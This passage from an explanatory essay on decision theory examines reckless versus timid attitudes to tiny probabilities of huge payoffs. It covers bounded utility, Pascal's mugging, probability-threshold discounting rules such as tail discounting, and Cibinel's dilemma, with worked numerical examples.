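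If a theory is not timid, then by some standard of what counts as slight, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. We can start with any sure payoff and keep making such trades. If each trade lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value, about 46,000 trades bring it below 10⁻²⁰. Each prospect is better than the one before it, so if the theory is transitive, the last is better than the first. The same argument works for any sure payoff and any final probability above zero, so the theory is reckless.

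Slight falls can take the probability below any level above zero, although falls that kept shrinking might never do so. A standard of closeness must count every probability within some interval around a level as close to it. Once the probability is within that interval, one trade can lower it to the level and the next can lower it further.

The proof doesn't use utilities or the Independence axiom, so any transitive rule that satisfies the strong claim must be timid, whether it bounds utility, ignores small probabilities or does something else.

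### What every timid rule must accept

A timid agent could defend refusing one of the devil's trades by arguing that the payoff is already enormous, so even a slight fall in its probability is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a sequence in which the loss is small and unlikely. Suppose a timid theory holds that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number. The 10% chance comes from a raffle in which drawing the golden ticket triggers a mechanism that saves 1,000 people.

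The mechanism can be changed so that it saves 10,000 people, except that 1% of the time it partly fails and saves 999. A second change makes it save 100,000, or 998 when it fails. After 1,000 changes it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody when it fails, so the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³. Each change multiplies the main prize by ten and loses at most one life, in a case that is 99 times less likely. If every change is an improvement, transitivity makes the final raffle better than the original, which contradicts the timid theory. So under that theory, at least one of the changes must not be an improvement.

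The bounded agent prefers the final raffle to the original because its utility from 1,000 lives is far below its bound. But it refuses the eighteenth change, which would raise the main prize from 10²⁰ lives to 10²¹ but save only 982 people instead of 983 when the mechanism fails. The threshold agent makes all 1,000 changes because every probability is well above one in a million. If the chance of drawing the golden ticket were 1.005 in a million, it would refuse the first change, which would lower the main prize's probability below the agent's threshold.

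The other general drawback is that things the agent cannot affect can influence its choices. Suppose that a distant galaxy has a one-half probability of containing 10²² good lives and is otherwise empty. One option creates 10³⁴ lives here if that galaxy is inhabited. The other creates 10²² lives here with a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹³, and only if the galaxy is empty. The first option creates a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, but the bounded agent chooses the second. If the galaxy is inhabited, total utility is already so close to the bound that 10³⁴ more lives add only 0.0001 units, or 0.00005 in expectation. If the galaxy is empty, 10²² lives add almost a billion units, or about 0.0005 in expectation.

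Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has a case like this, in which the option a trillion times larger and likelier is not better. For the threshold agent, this happens when the probability that the galaxy is inhabited is just under one in a million and the second option raises the total probability of 10²² lives to just over one in a million. They think some dependence on distant lives may be tolerable, but not dependence this extreme. The "Lingering doubt" case supports a similar objection to bounded utility, and this argument extends it to every timid rule.

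An agent could avoid this problem by giving less weight to distant lives, or by counting only the difference its own act makes. Either way, it would have to justify treating equally good lives differently. Beckstead and Thomas also find it strange for unaffected lives to matter so much even when they are nearby.

### The reply from those who accept timidity

Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that these costs don't justify becoming reckless. In his view, some of the arguments for recklessness count against only particular ways of avoiding it, and the rest raise problems that reckless agents also face in nearly the same form. He compares decision theories to classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects but fails for very small masses and very high speeds. He sees no good reason to trust expected value at the extremes.

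Barrett's case against recklessness draws on two results of Beckstead and Thomas, who describe the costs of both recklessness and timidity. One result generalises the St Petersburg game. If a theory is reckless, then for any payoff x₀ there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure. There is also an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and so on. Suppose a single gamble pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on without end. It never pays less than a gamble with a 1/4 chance of x₂ and otherwise nothing, so it is at least as good as that gamble and therefore better than x₁. By the same reasoning, it is better than x₂, x₃ and every other payoff it can have.

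This conflicts with the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. By that principle, the gamble would be better than itself. If two separate gambles of this kind have the same prizes, neither is better beforehand, but once the first has paid out, a reckless agent would trade its prize, whatever it was, for the second gamble.

The other result concerns infinite payoffs. If some finite prize at a given probability is better than a sure gain, then an infinite prize at the same probability should be better too. A reckless agent therefore prefers any chance, however small, of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It could build a utopia, but if it reasons this way it will probably spend nearly everything on looking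 for infinite value instead.

These results show that both sides have problems, but not that the problems are equally serious. A reckless agent makes every change in the raffle, which has only finitely many outcomes, whereas the results against recklessness rely on gambles with infinitely many outcomes or infinite payoffs. Someone who doubts that such gambles are possible has less reason to reject recklessness. But Barrett's main evidence against recklessness doesn't depend on them. He finds it plainly wrong to give up a thousand certain lives for a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ lives, and says that reflection only strengthens his conviction.

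### Permission instead of a requirement

An agent might also lack a preference between the sure gain and the gamble. Such an agent isn't reckless, because it doesn't prefer the gamble. Since timidity is defined by the phrase "no worse than", such gaps in preference can make a theory timid.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends a middle position called permissivism, on which rationality requires neither reckless preferences nor the opposite. An agent may maximise expected utility with any bounded utility function that always ranks better outcomes higher, and may also have incomplete preferences. Permissivism rules out only the most comprehensive versions of both extremes.

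He excludes full recklessness because of a money pump. An agent chooses between two tickets that depend on tosses of a blue coin, one of which always pays more than the other. If it takes the better ticket, it can later swap the payout for an unplayed ticket on a green coin, which has a worse set of prizes than either blue ticket. All three tickets are gambles of the endless kind above. A reckless agent prefers the unplayed green ticket to any payout, so it knows that it would swap. It therefore takes the worse blue ticket to avoid ending up with the green one, although it would certainly have done better by taking the better blue ticket and keeping the payout.

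The opposite extreme also fails. Tarsney (2023) argues that real choices rarely set a sure thing against a tiny chance. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. Someone who objects to long shots should therefore also refuse to give up a sure benefit for a tiny increase in the probability of an enormous one, whatever the initial probability.

An agent that always refuses a tiny chance of a larger payoff, whatever its size, must have circular preferences. Suppose there are a million equally likely states of the world, with a different number of lives saved in each. Each step saves one more life in every state and a million fewer in just one state, using a different state each time. An agent that always prefers saving one life for certain to a one in a million chance of saving any larger number regards each step as an improvement. But after a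 million steps, every state has gained and lost a million lives, so the agent is back where it started. An agent that ranks prospects consistently must therefore accept some tiny shifts in probability, even if it satisfies the strong claim when the alternative is a sure thing. The threshold agent, for instance, would give up saving one life for certain to raise a 10% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ people by 10⁻²⁰.

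Permissivism leaves the agent free to take or decline the opening bet, which some will regard as too little guidance. Tarsney argues that the agent has less freedom in practice. We are very uncertain about how much good and bad the world contains beyond our influence. When we add that uncertainty to each option, the one with the higher expected value is often at least as likely as its rival to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. On any reasonable theory, the agent should then choose it. In sufficiently extreme cases, the argument no longer applies and the agent is again free to choose either option.

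### Declining by disbelief

An agent can also refuse while keeping unbounded utility and maximising expected utility, if it doesn't believe that the prize has the stated probability.

An agent's confidence could fall as the promised prize grows, as Peter Baumann recommends for Pascal's mugger. To refuse every offer in favour of one sure life, an agent with u(n) = n must give a promise of N lives a probability no greater than 1/N. Kosonen writes that if the victim has some credence in the mugger delivering any finite amount, the mugger can raise the offer until it is worth taking, but this doesn't follow if credence falls quickly enough. A victim who gives a promise of N lives a probability of 1/(2N) always has some credence in it, yet expects only half a life from every offer. If the probability is 1/√N instead, the expected gain is √N, so a large enough offer is worth taking.

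When one act could lead to many different payoffs, the probabilities have to fall faster than the prizes rise. In the St Petersburg game, the probabilities fall only in proportion as the prizes rise, and the expected payoff is infinite.

This approach suits promises from strangers, since a stranger can easily promise more, but larger promises are harder to keep. It is much less plausible when the odds come from a known mechanism. For example, a fair coin's chance of landing heads 66 times in a row doesn't depend on how many people will benefit. Extreme disbelief is also hard to overcome with evidence. Raising a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to about one half takes evidence as strong as 332 correct predictions of a fair coin, and no feasible amount would be enough for a probability of one in Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3.

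Another option, which Kosonen lists, is to conditionalise on what one knows. An agent that knows the long shot will fail can rule out the prize and calculate expected utility over the remaining outcomes. But the agent can't know that the long shot will fail just because it is improbable. There are about 7 × 10¹⁹ possible sequences of 66 coin tosses, all equally improbable. If low probability were enough for knowledge, the agent would know of each sequence that it won't occur, while being certain that one of them will.

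The agent might instead assign a probability of zero. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that this is sometimes reasonable because evidence has limited resolution. Our evidence about a bizarre offer may not distinguish a probability of 10⁻²⁰ from 10⁻³⁰ or from zero. Rethink Priorities thinks that rounding down for this reason avoids many of the objections to a choice rule that ignores small probabilities, such as that it gives bad advice or none when every option falls below the threshold.

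Rounding a belief down to zero affects more than one choice. If a million independent hazards each have a probability of one in a billion, the probability that at least one occurs is about one in a thousand. An agent that rounds each of them to zero must either conclude that the combined probability is also zero or hold inconsistent beliefs. If the agent updates in the standard way, no evidence can later raise a probability from zero. Kosonen adds that standard versions of expected utility theory violate dominance when a possible state has a probability of zero. Two options that differ only in that state have the same expected utility, even though one might turn out better and can't turn out worse. An agent that assigns zero probability to the mugger being honest would be indifferent to his offer even if it were free.

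## Ways of ignoring improbable outcomes

An agent can also keep its beliefs unchanged and ignore improbable outcomes only when making decisions. It can believe that the long shot in the opening bet has exactly a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success, and still give that chance no weight in deciding whom to save. It is hard to state a rule that does this sensibly for every prospect, particularly those with many possible outcomes.

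### The simple rule

The simplest threshold rule has three steps:

1. Drop every outcome whose probability is below the threshold.
2. Divide the probabilities of the remaining outcomes by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
3. Choose the prospect with the highest expected utility under the new probabilities.

Kosonen calls this Naive Discounting. Suppose the threshold agent evaluates a rescue that has a 60% chance of saving 100 people, a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of saving 10¹⁵ people, and otherwise saves 20. The agent ignores the largest outcome because its probability is below one in a million. It then rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1, which barely changes them because they already sum to 0.9999995. The agent therefore values the rescue at about 68 lives. An agent that ignored nothing would value it at about 500 million.

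Step 2 is needed because dropping an outcome would otherwise have the same effect as giving it a utility of zero. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so the agent's choices would depend on where it happened to put the zero.

Two philosophers recently revived Nicolaus Bernoulli's idea. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, used it to solve a puzzle called the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

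1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

The sum of the terms in this order approaches 0.69. Reordering them can make the sum approach any other number, and nothing about the game makes one order correct. A probability threshold leaves only finitely many terms, and their sum is the same in any order. With a threshold of one in a million, the first nineteen terms remain and the game is worth about 0.72.

On Smith's view, as Kosonen reports it, rationality permits agents to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to, and the threshold for ignoring them can differ between situations. Smith also thinks this permission may not apply to prospects with finitely many outcomes. If it doesn't, his view doesn't help with the opening bet, which has only two outcomes.

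Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) goes further and, according to Kosonen, argues that agents ought to ignore very small probabilities. One reason for wanting such a rule is that Daniel Bernoulli's remedy for the St Petersburg game depends on the prizes being money. If the prizes are days of life instead, and each day is as good as the one before, the remedy fails. Monton admitted that he did not yet have a fully satisfactory decision theory.

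### When every outcome is improbable

Suppose someone offers the threshold agent an even chance of ten happy years, and otherwise nothing. If "ten happy years" counts as a single outcome, the offer is worth five happy years. But those ten years could unfold in a million equally likely ways, with different friends, jobs and holidays. If each way counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the agent drops them all. Only "nothing" remains, and step 2 raises its probability to one, so the agent regards the offer as worthless.

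Beckstead and Thomas object both to this verdict and to its dependence on how finely we describe the outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the problem under the name "partition sensitivity". The problem is worse for continuous quantities. If an agent will live for a random extra time between zero and one year, each exact length has a probability of zero. The simple rule then drops every outcome, and step 2 would require dividing by zero.

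One repair is to treat two outcomes as the same whenever the agent has no preference between them. This works if the million ways of living ten happy years are equally good, but not if each is slightly better or worse than the others. In that case, Kosonen suggests, the agent could lower its threshold until it no longer ignores all the outcomes. No positive threshold is low enough for a continuous quantity. Kosonen adds that a defender might not worry about such cases if they are rare in practice.

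The agent could instead pool similar outcomes before applying the threshold, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes. Suppose two lotteries each have two prizes, and each prize has a probability of one in 1.5 million. The prizes are ten million units of utility and one unit in the first lottery, and ten million and nine million in the second. Each prize alone is below a threshold of one in a million, but the two prizes in a lottery have a combined probability of about 1.33 in a million. If the agent pools them and uses their average value, the lotteries are worth about 6.7 and 12.7 units, so it prefers either lottery to one unit for certain.

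That seems reasonable for the lottery with two large prizes. But the other lottery gets nearly all its value from a chance of ten million units, which the agent would have ignored if no one had added a tiny consolation prize. So the essay proposes pooling only payoffs of similar size, for example within a factor of ten. But suppose a prospect has two million equally likely payoffs, each a hundred times the one before. No two are similar enough to pool, so the agent ignores them all. The essay concedes that its proposal fails here, but doubts that any theory handles this prospect well, since the prospect's expected value is also many orders of magnitude away from almost every payoff.

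The simple rule has another defect that pooling doesn't fix. If a free ticket has a one in two million chance of winning a million dollars, the threshold agent is indifferent between taking it and leaving it. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out at least as well in every state and better in some. According to Kosonen, Monton responds by adding dominance reasoning to the rule and pointing out that expected utility theory also has trouble with dominance when a state has zero probability.

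### Breaking ties

The obvious way to handle the free ticket is to let improbable outcomes break ties, which Kosonen calls Lexical Discounting. The agent first ranks prospects by the simple rule. If two prospects tie, it ranks them by their ordinary expected utility, including improbable outcomes. The free ticket is then better than no ticket.

The remedy fails when the simple rule gives a definite but wrong answer. Kosonen uses two prospects, with dollars as utility and an unrealistic threshold of 3% to keep the numbers short:

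| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Prospect B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays at least as much as A in every column and more in one. But $100 has a probability of only 1% under A and 2% under B, so the agent ignores that outcome in both. This leaves A with a 50% chance of $10 out of the remaining 99%, worth about $5.05, and B with a 49% chance out of the remaining 98%, worth exactly $5. The agent therefore chooses A, with no tie to break. It would still choose A if every $100 in the table were a billion dollars.

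Tie-breaking also brings back recklessness among prospects that have only negligible chances of doing any good. These prospects tie at zero, so the agent compares them by their unlimited expected utility. It would choose a 10⁻³⁰ chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ people over a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving a thousand. Kosonen notes that adding thresholds below the main one might help, with each range of probabilities taking priority over the ranges below it.

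### Ignoring states instead of outcomes

The agent went wrong with A and B because it ignored different events in each. In the case where the number of dollars depends on a draw, it ignored the second column for B but not for A. State Discounting avoids this by ignoring improbable states, which are events that settle what each option would pay, rather than improbable outcomes. Both 1% columns are improbable states, so the agent ignores them for A and B alike. The two prospects then tie, and ordinary expected utility breaks the tie in favor of B.

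We now need to decide how to divide the world into states, because any state can be divided into parts improbable enough to ignore. Kosonen considers merging states when the differences between them don't affect any option's payoff. The division then depends on which options the agent is comparing. She examines three versions of this approach.

Pairwise State Discounting compares two options at a time and divides the world separately for each pair. It can lead to cyclic preferences. Suppose that a machine draws a number from 1 to 100 and that the threshold is 2%, so that a state with a probability of exactly 2% still counts:

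| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect P | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Prospect Q | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Prospect R | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares P with Q, the numbers 1 and 2 make up one state with a probability of 2%, which is high enough to count. The agent values P at $20 and prefers it to Q. When it compares Q with R, the number 1 is a state on its own, with a probability of 1%. The agent ignores that state, so it values Q at $10 and R at $1. When it compares R with P, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because R pays differently in each. The agent ignores both, so it values R at $1 and P at nothing. It therefore prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, and has no best option when all three are available.

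Set-Dependent State Discounting divides the world into states by considering all the available options together. With P, Q and R on offer, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and the agent ignores both. It then ranks Q first, R second and P last, without a cycle. But if R is withdrawn, the numbers 1 and 2 merge into one state that the agent doesn't ignore, and it prefers P to Q, so removing an option it wouldn't have chosen changes its choice between the other two.

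Both of these versions also fail when the prospects depend on separate events. Suppose A depends on one coin and B on another, and each coin can land on its edge. A pays $10 on heads (50%), nothing on tails (49%) and $100 on the edge (1%). B has the same payoffs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. With a 3% threshold, the agent ignores every state in which either coin lands on its edge, and prefers A because its expected payoff is then $5.05, compared with $5 for B. Yet B gives the same 51% chance of at least $10 and twice the chance of $100. Preferring A therefore violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a higher chance of reaching some level.

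Baseline State Discounting compares each option only with doing nothing, so an option's score doesn't depend on the alternatives and cycles cannot arise. But it still ranks A above B in the original table, even though B pays at least as much in every column. A pays $100 in a 1% state, and B pays $100 in a 2% state. The agent ignores the first state when scoring A and the second when scoring B, which leaves A with $5.05 and B with $5.

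### Counting the chance of at least so much

A better approach is to ask how likely a prospect is to do at least as well as a given level. Stochastic Discounting, as Kosonen defines it, builds up the value of a prospect in layers. If the possible gains have utilities u₁ < u₂ < u₃ < …, the value is

P(at least u₁) · u₁ + P(at least u₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + P(at least u₃) · (u₃ − u₂) + …

and the agent stops at the last level that it has a non-negligible chance of reaching. It treats any higher prize as if it were a prize at that level. Losses work in the same way, and the agent uses ordinary expected utility to break ties.

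For A and B, the layer from zero to $10 has a probability of 51% and contributes $5.10. The layer from $10 to $100 has a probability of only 1% under A and 2% under B, so the agent leaves it out of both. The prospects therefore tie, although B has the higher ordinary expected utility, at $6.90 compared with $6 for A. The method also handles the case of ten happy years, because the chance of getting something at least as good as the worst version of those years is still one half, however many ways they could unfold.

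The agent needs a zero from which to measure gains and losses. Kosonen's absolutist version uses an objectively neutral level of total utility, and her baseline version uses what would happen if the agent did nothing. Suppose an agent who ignores probabilities below 2% has $2,000 and can take either $1 for sure or a gamble with a 99% chance of winning $10 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000. On the baseline version, the agent ignores the possible loss and values the gamble at $9.90, so the agent gambles. On the absolutist version, the agent compares final amounts of money. The gamble leaves at least $1,000 for certain and $2,010 with 99% probability, which makes it worth $1,999.90. The sure dollar leaves $2,001, so the agent takes it.

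Under the absolutist version, oddly, the victim of Pascal's mugger may pay if they already think there is a non-negligible chance of going to heaven, because outcomes as good as what the mugger promises are then not negligible. This doesn't happen under the baseline version, where only what the mugger would add counts.

Neither version satisfies Independence. Suppose the threshold agent adopts Stochastic Discounting and has a 0.999999 chance of saving one life, and otherwise saves nobody. It would trade this for a prospect that saves one life with probability 0.9999995 and otherwise kills 10¹⁰⁰ people, because it ignores the 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of the killing and the chance of saving the one life is higher. The trade replaces a one-in-a-million chance of saving nobody with equal chances of saving one person and killing 10¹⁰⁰. But the agent would refuse an even gamble between those two outcomes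 if it were offered by itself.

### Tail discounting

The threshold rule that best survives these objections is tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas constructed but don't endorse. It orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end.

Let ε be the threshold. An outcome is in the left tail if the chance of doing that badly or worse is less than ε, and in the right tail if the chance of doing that well or better is less than ε. Every other outcome is normal. The agent prefers the prospect with the higher expected value given that a normal outcome occurs, and uses tail outcomes only to break ties. An outcome at the edge of a tail can have some of its probability inside the tail and some outside.

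With ε at 3%, the agent removes 3% from each end of A and B. At the bottom, this reduces the 49% chance of nothing to 46% for both. At the top of A, it removes the 1% chance of $100 and 2% of the 50% chance of $10. At the top of B, it removes the 2% chance of $100 and 1% of the 49% chance of $10. Both prospects keep a 48% chance of $10 out of a remaining total of 94%, so each is worth about $5.11. The agent then breaks the tie in favor of B because B has the better chance of $100.

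Tail discounting needs only a ranking of outcomes and their utilities, not a neutral level. It also works for continuous quantities. For an extra lifespan chosen at random between zero and one year, the threshold agent would ignore the shortest and longest millionth of the range and value the prospect at half a year.

Beckstead and Thomas also state the rule as an extreme form of Buchak's theory, with a function r that is almost flat near zero and near one:

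- r(p) = pι when p is at most ε;
- r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ι when p is at least 1 − ε;
- r rises in a straight line between these two points.

Here ι is an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number. The function r weights outcomes as in Buchak's theory. Without the infinitesimals, r(p) is zero up to ε, (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε) between ε and 1 − ε, and one from 1 − ε upwards. The infinitesimals matter only when options are otherwise equal. They make r rise everywhere, so a higher chance of a better outcome always makes an option better.

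Beckstead and Thomas point out that tail discounting, formulated this way, satisfies dominance and the most important of Buchak's other axioms, so arguments for her theory can partly support tail discounting.

It also shows that tail discounting differs from the simple rule for probabilities above the threshold. Suppose a prize has a probability of 1.1 in a million. Under the simple rule, the threshold agent would give up saving one life for this chance to save about 909,000 people. Under tail discounting with the same threshold, the agent would require about ten million people, because only the 0.1 in a million above the threshold counts.

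Tail discounting shares some defects with Stochastic Discounting. Kosonen shows that it violates Independence and can lead someone to pay Pascal's mugger if they already have a non-negligible chance of an equally good outcome. She suggests a baseline version that trims the gains and losses an option would cause, rather than its final outcomes.

### Just above and just below the threshold

The agent's choices change abruptly at the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas call this threshold timidity. An option that offers a payoff with a probability below the threshold is never better than one that offers a payoff with a probability above it, however much larger the first payoff is and however close the two probabilities are. For instance, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability a trillionth of a percent below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability a trillionth of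 a percent above it.

This is stronger than ordinary timidity, and bounded utility doesn't lead to it. It looks even worse when the payoffs are bad, because the threshold agent prefers a chance just below one in a million of creating 10⁸⁰ miserable lives to a chance just above one in a million of creating a single miserable life.

Threshold timidity also weakens the case for having a threshold. If a prize has a probability of 0.9 in a million, the threshold agent would not give up saving one life for it, however large the prize. At 1.1 in a million, the agent would give up saving all eight billion people alive for a chance to save 7.3 × 10¹⁵. Someone who finds the first gamble foolish is unlikely to find the second sensible. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold rules out all the objectionable long shots and no others.

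They mention a possible reply, which is that perhaps the threshold should be vague because it is vague which long shots are objectionable. The threshold agent might then definitely ignore probabilities below 0.5 in a million and definitely count those above two in a million, with no definite answer in between. This removes the need to defend an exact number, but most of the objection remains. Increasing the probability fourfold still takes the agent from refusing the bet, however large the prize, to giving up any number of sure lives for a chance at a large enough prize. The agent also still needs some way to choose between a sure gain and a bet in the vague range.

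Another reply is to make the weight fall smoothly to zero as the probability approaches the threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* attributes this idea to Monton and argues that prizes with probabilities just above the threshold should be almost worthless if those just below are worthless. Tail discounting already has this property. If the threshold is one in a million, a probability of 1.001 in a million gets a weight of only about one in a billion. This works for a prize of fixed size. At that probability, a prize of a million lives is worth a thousandth of a life, close to the zero it would be worth just below the threshold. But a prize of 10²⁰ lives is worth 100 billion lives, so threshold timidity remains. The essay accepts this as an advantage, because anyone who thinks that sufficiently improbable prizes are worthless should prefer a modest but more probable prize.

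### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that the trouble with these repairs is general. His argument has four steps:

1. The view under attack tells agents to ignore outcomes whose probabilities are small enough.
2. Some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, and intuitively an agent should ignore none of them.
3. The view therefore needs a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore and which to count.
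4. Any such procedure either gives fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected utility theory with unbounded utility, or leads to cyclic preferences.

The first two steps are hard to reject. Anyone who accepts the first must account for the even chance of ten happy years. Most of the dispute therefore concerns the fourth step, and some of the rules above illustrate the two sides of that dispute.

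Lowering the threshold whenever every outcome's probability falls below it can lead to fanatical verdicts. Imagine a lottery with 10²⁰ equally likely tickets. One ticket saves 10¹⁰⁰ people, and each of the others adds a different fraction of a second to somebody's life. Every outcome has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the agent lowers its threshold to 10⁻²⁰ to count any of them. The chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ people then counts too, and the agent enters the lottery rather than save one life for certain, which is almost the same choice as in the opening bet. Pairwise State Discounting faces the other problem in the dilemma, as its ranking of P, Q and R shows.

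Cibinel argues that a defender who lets the threshold vary with the context still ends up with either fanatical verdicts or cyclic preferences. His targets also include tail discounting, which is the hardest case for him because it gives a sensible answer about the lottery. The ticket that saves 10¹⁰⁰ people lies in the right tail, so the agent ignores it and counts most of the others. Tail discounting also scores each prospect independently of the others, so the agent's preferences can't be cyclic. If Cibinel's dilemma is sound, tail discounting must therefore give fanatical verdicts in some cases.

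The threshold agent would give up one sure life to raise a 10% chance of an enormous prize by 10⁻²⁰. An agent who uses tail discounting would do the same, because a prize with a 10% chance is well outside the tail.

The defender can accept this verdict but deny that it is as bad as taking the opening bet. As Tarsney's example of a million equally likely states showed, any agent with consistent preferences must accept some shifts of this kind, whether or not it has a threshold. Unlike expected utility theory with unbounded utility, tail discounting still declines the opening bet and every other bet with a single prize at a probability below ε, though many people want more than this from a threshold rule.

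Kosonen considers another possible reply to the problems with dominance, which is to remove every dominated option first and then apply a threshold rule to the rest. She thinks this looks ad hoc, although some may accept it because it fits intuition better. It doesn't prevent cyclic preferences, since none of P, Q and R dominates another. All three remain after the first stage, and the agent has the same cyclic preferences as before.

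Cibinel concludes that, without a general framework to justify ignoring small probabilities, we must either accept the drawbacks of fanaticism or question whether normative decision theory is viable. He doesn't treat bounded utility as a third option because the dilemma concerns agents with unbounded utility.

### Where to put the threshold

Buffon's limit of one in 10,000 came from a danger that healthy people ignore. According to Kosonen, the French mathematician Condorcet used mortality tables differently. He compared the chance that a man of 47 would die on a given day with the chance for a man of 37. The difference was one in 144,768, and he took that as his limit, reasoning that a man of 47 doesn't worry about the extra danger. Monton's threshold is far lower. He regards the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row, about one in 1.1 quadrillion, as negligible.

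These proposals differ by eleven orders of magnitude, and high and low thresholds have opposite drawbacks. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the risk of dying in a car as roughly one in a million for every 500 miles. With Buffon's threshold, a driver who considers one journey at a time would ignore this risk on any journey shorter than 50,000 miles. With Monton's, the driver would take it into account on any journey longer than a millimetre. But an agent with Monton's threshold would give up saving a thousand lives for certain in exchange for a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of saving a large enough number of people, a choice that most people who dislike long shots would dislike.

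Monton thinks the threshold is subjective, so each agent may choose its own. Kosonen finds this reasonable for personal preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospect is better. If one charity ignores chances below one in a million and another ignores only chances below one in a quadrillion, they can disagree about which of two rescues is better even if neither is mistaken about the facts.

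A less arbitrary method would be to ask how often an outcome would occur over a lifetime of similar gambles. Someone who took ten gambles a day for 80 years would take about 292,000. A prize with a probability of one in 100,000 would come up about three times, and one with a probability of one in a million about 0.3 times. The prize in the opening bet would come up about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ times. One could then ignore any prize that would come up less than once on average, which puts the threshold at about one in 292,000.

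That threshold is too high for its purpose. An average of 0.3 occurrences still means about a one in four chance of winning at least once, and few people would call that negligible. To keep the lifetime chance of winning below 1%, the threshold would have to be about one in 29 million. The method depends on how many gambles count as similar and on whose lifetime is relevant. A million people who each made these gambles would need a threshold a million times lower if they considered their choices together. The method still requires judgement, but it replaces a question about tiny probabilities with questions about lifetime chances, about which people have better intuitions.

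Rethink Priorities' argument about the limited resolution of evidence suggests setting the threshold at the probability below which an agent's estimates become unreliable. The threshold would then depend on the quality of the evidence. Estimates about a stranger's promise of magical rewards might already be worthless at one in a billion, while estimates about a coin that has passed every test of fairness could be reliable at one in a quadrillion. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but it doesn't support ignoring a small probability that the agent knows accurately, such as the chance of 66 heads in a row from a fair coin.

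## Choices that tell the two apart

The bounded agent and the threshold agent make the same choice when the outcomes are certain, because both prefer saving more lives to saving fewer. A reader commenting on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a blog post about Pascal's mugging, noted that squeezing an unbounded utility function into a finite interval preserves the order of outcomes and changes only choices between bets. We can therefore distinguish the two agents only by their choices between bets, and some bets are much more informative than others.

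### Four choices

The table gives the expected utility of each sure gain and of the gamble offered in its place. A gamble that fails saves nobody.

| Sure gain | Gamble | Bounded agent | Threshold agent | Who gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 life | 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 against 10⁻¹¹ | 1 against 0 | neither |
| 1 life | 0.1 chance of 100 | 1 against 10 | 1 against 10 | both |
| 10¹² lives | ½ chance of 10²⁰ | 999 million against 500 million | 10¹² against 5 × 10¹⁹ | only the threshold agent |
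| 1 life | 10⁻⁷ chance of 10⁸ | 1 against 9.1 | 1 against 0 | only the bounded agent |

The threshold agent multiplies lives by probability, but counts the prizes at 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁷ as nothing because both probabilities are below one in a million. For the bounded agent, we first have to convert lives into utility. One life has a utility of 1/(1 + 10⁻⁹), which is almost exactly 1, and 10¹² lives have a utility of 10¹²/1,001, or about 999 million. The gambles work out as follows:

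- 10⁻²⁰ × u(10¹⁰⁰) ≈ 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁻¹¹
- 0.1 × u(100) = 0.1 × 100/(1 + 10⁻⁷) ≈ 10
- ½ × u(10²⁰) = ½ × 10²⁰/(1 + 10¹¹) ≈ 500 million
- 10⁻⁷ × u(10⁸) = 10⁻⁷ × 10⁸/1.1 ≈ 9.1

Neither agent is more cautious than the other in general. The bounded agent's cut-off probability, c/(c + K), rises with the sure gain it would give up, from about one in a billion for one life to 0.999 for 10¹² lives. The threshold agent's cut-off is one in a million whatever the sure gain. The two cut-offs are equal when the sure gain is about 1,000 lives. Below that, the bounded agent will take some long shots that the threshold agent ignores, and above it, the threshold agent will take risks that the bounded agent refuses however large the prize.

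A bet separates the two agents if its probability lies between their cut-offs and its prize is large enough. When the alternative is saving a million lives for sure, the bounded agent's cut-off is about one in 1,000. At odds of one in 10,000, the threshold agent accepts any prize above ten billion lives, and the bounded agent accepts none. The agents can also disagree at probabilities above both cut-offs, because they require different prizes. To give up a billion sure lives for a 60% chance of saving more, the threshold agent requires a prize of about 1.67 billion lives and the bounded agent requires five billion.

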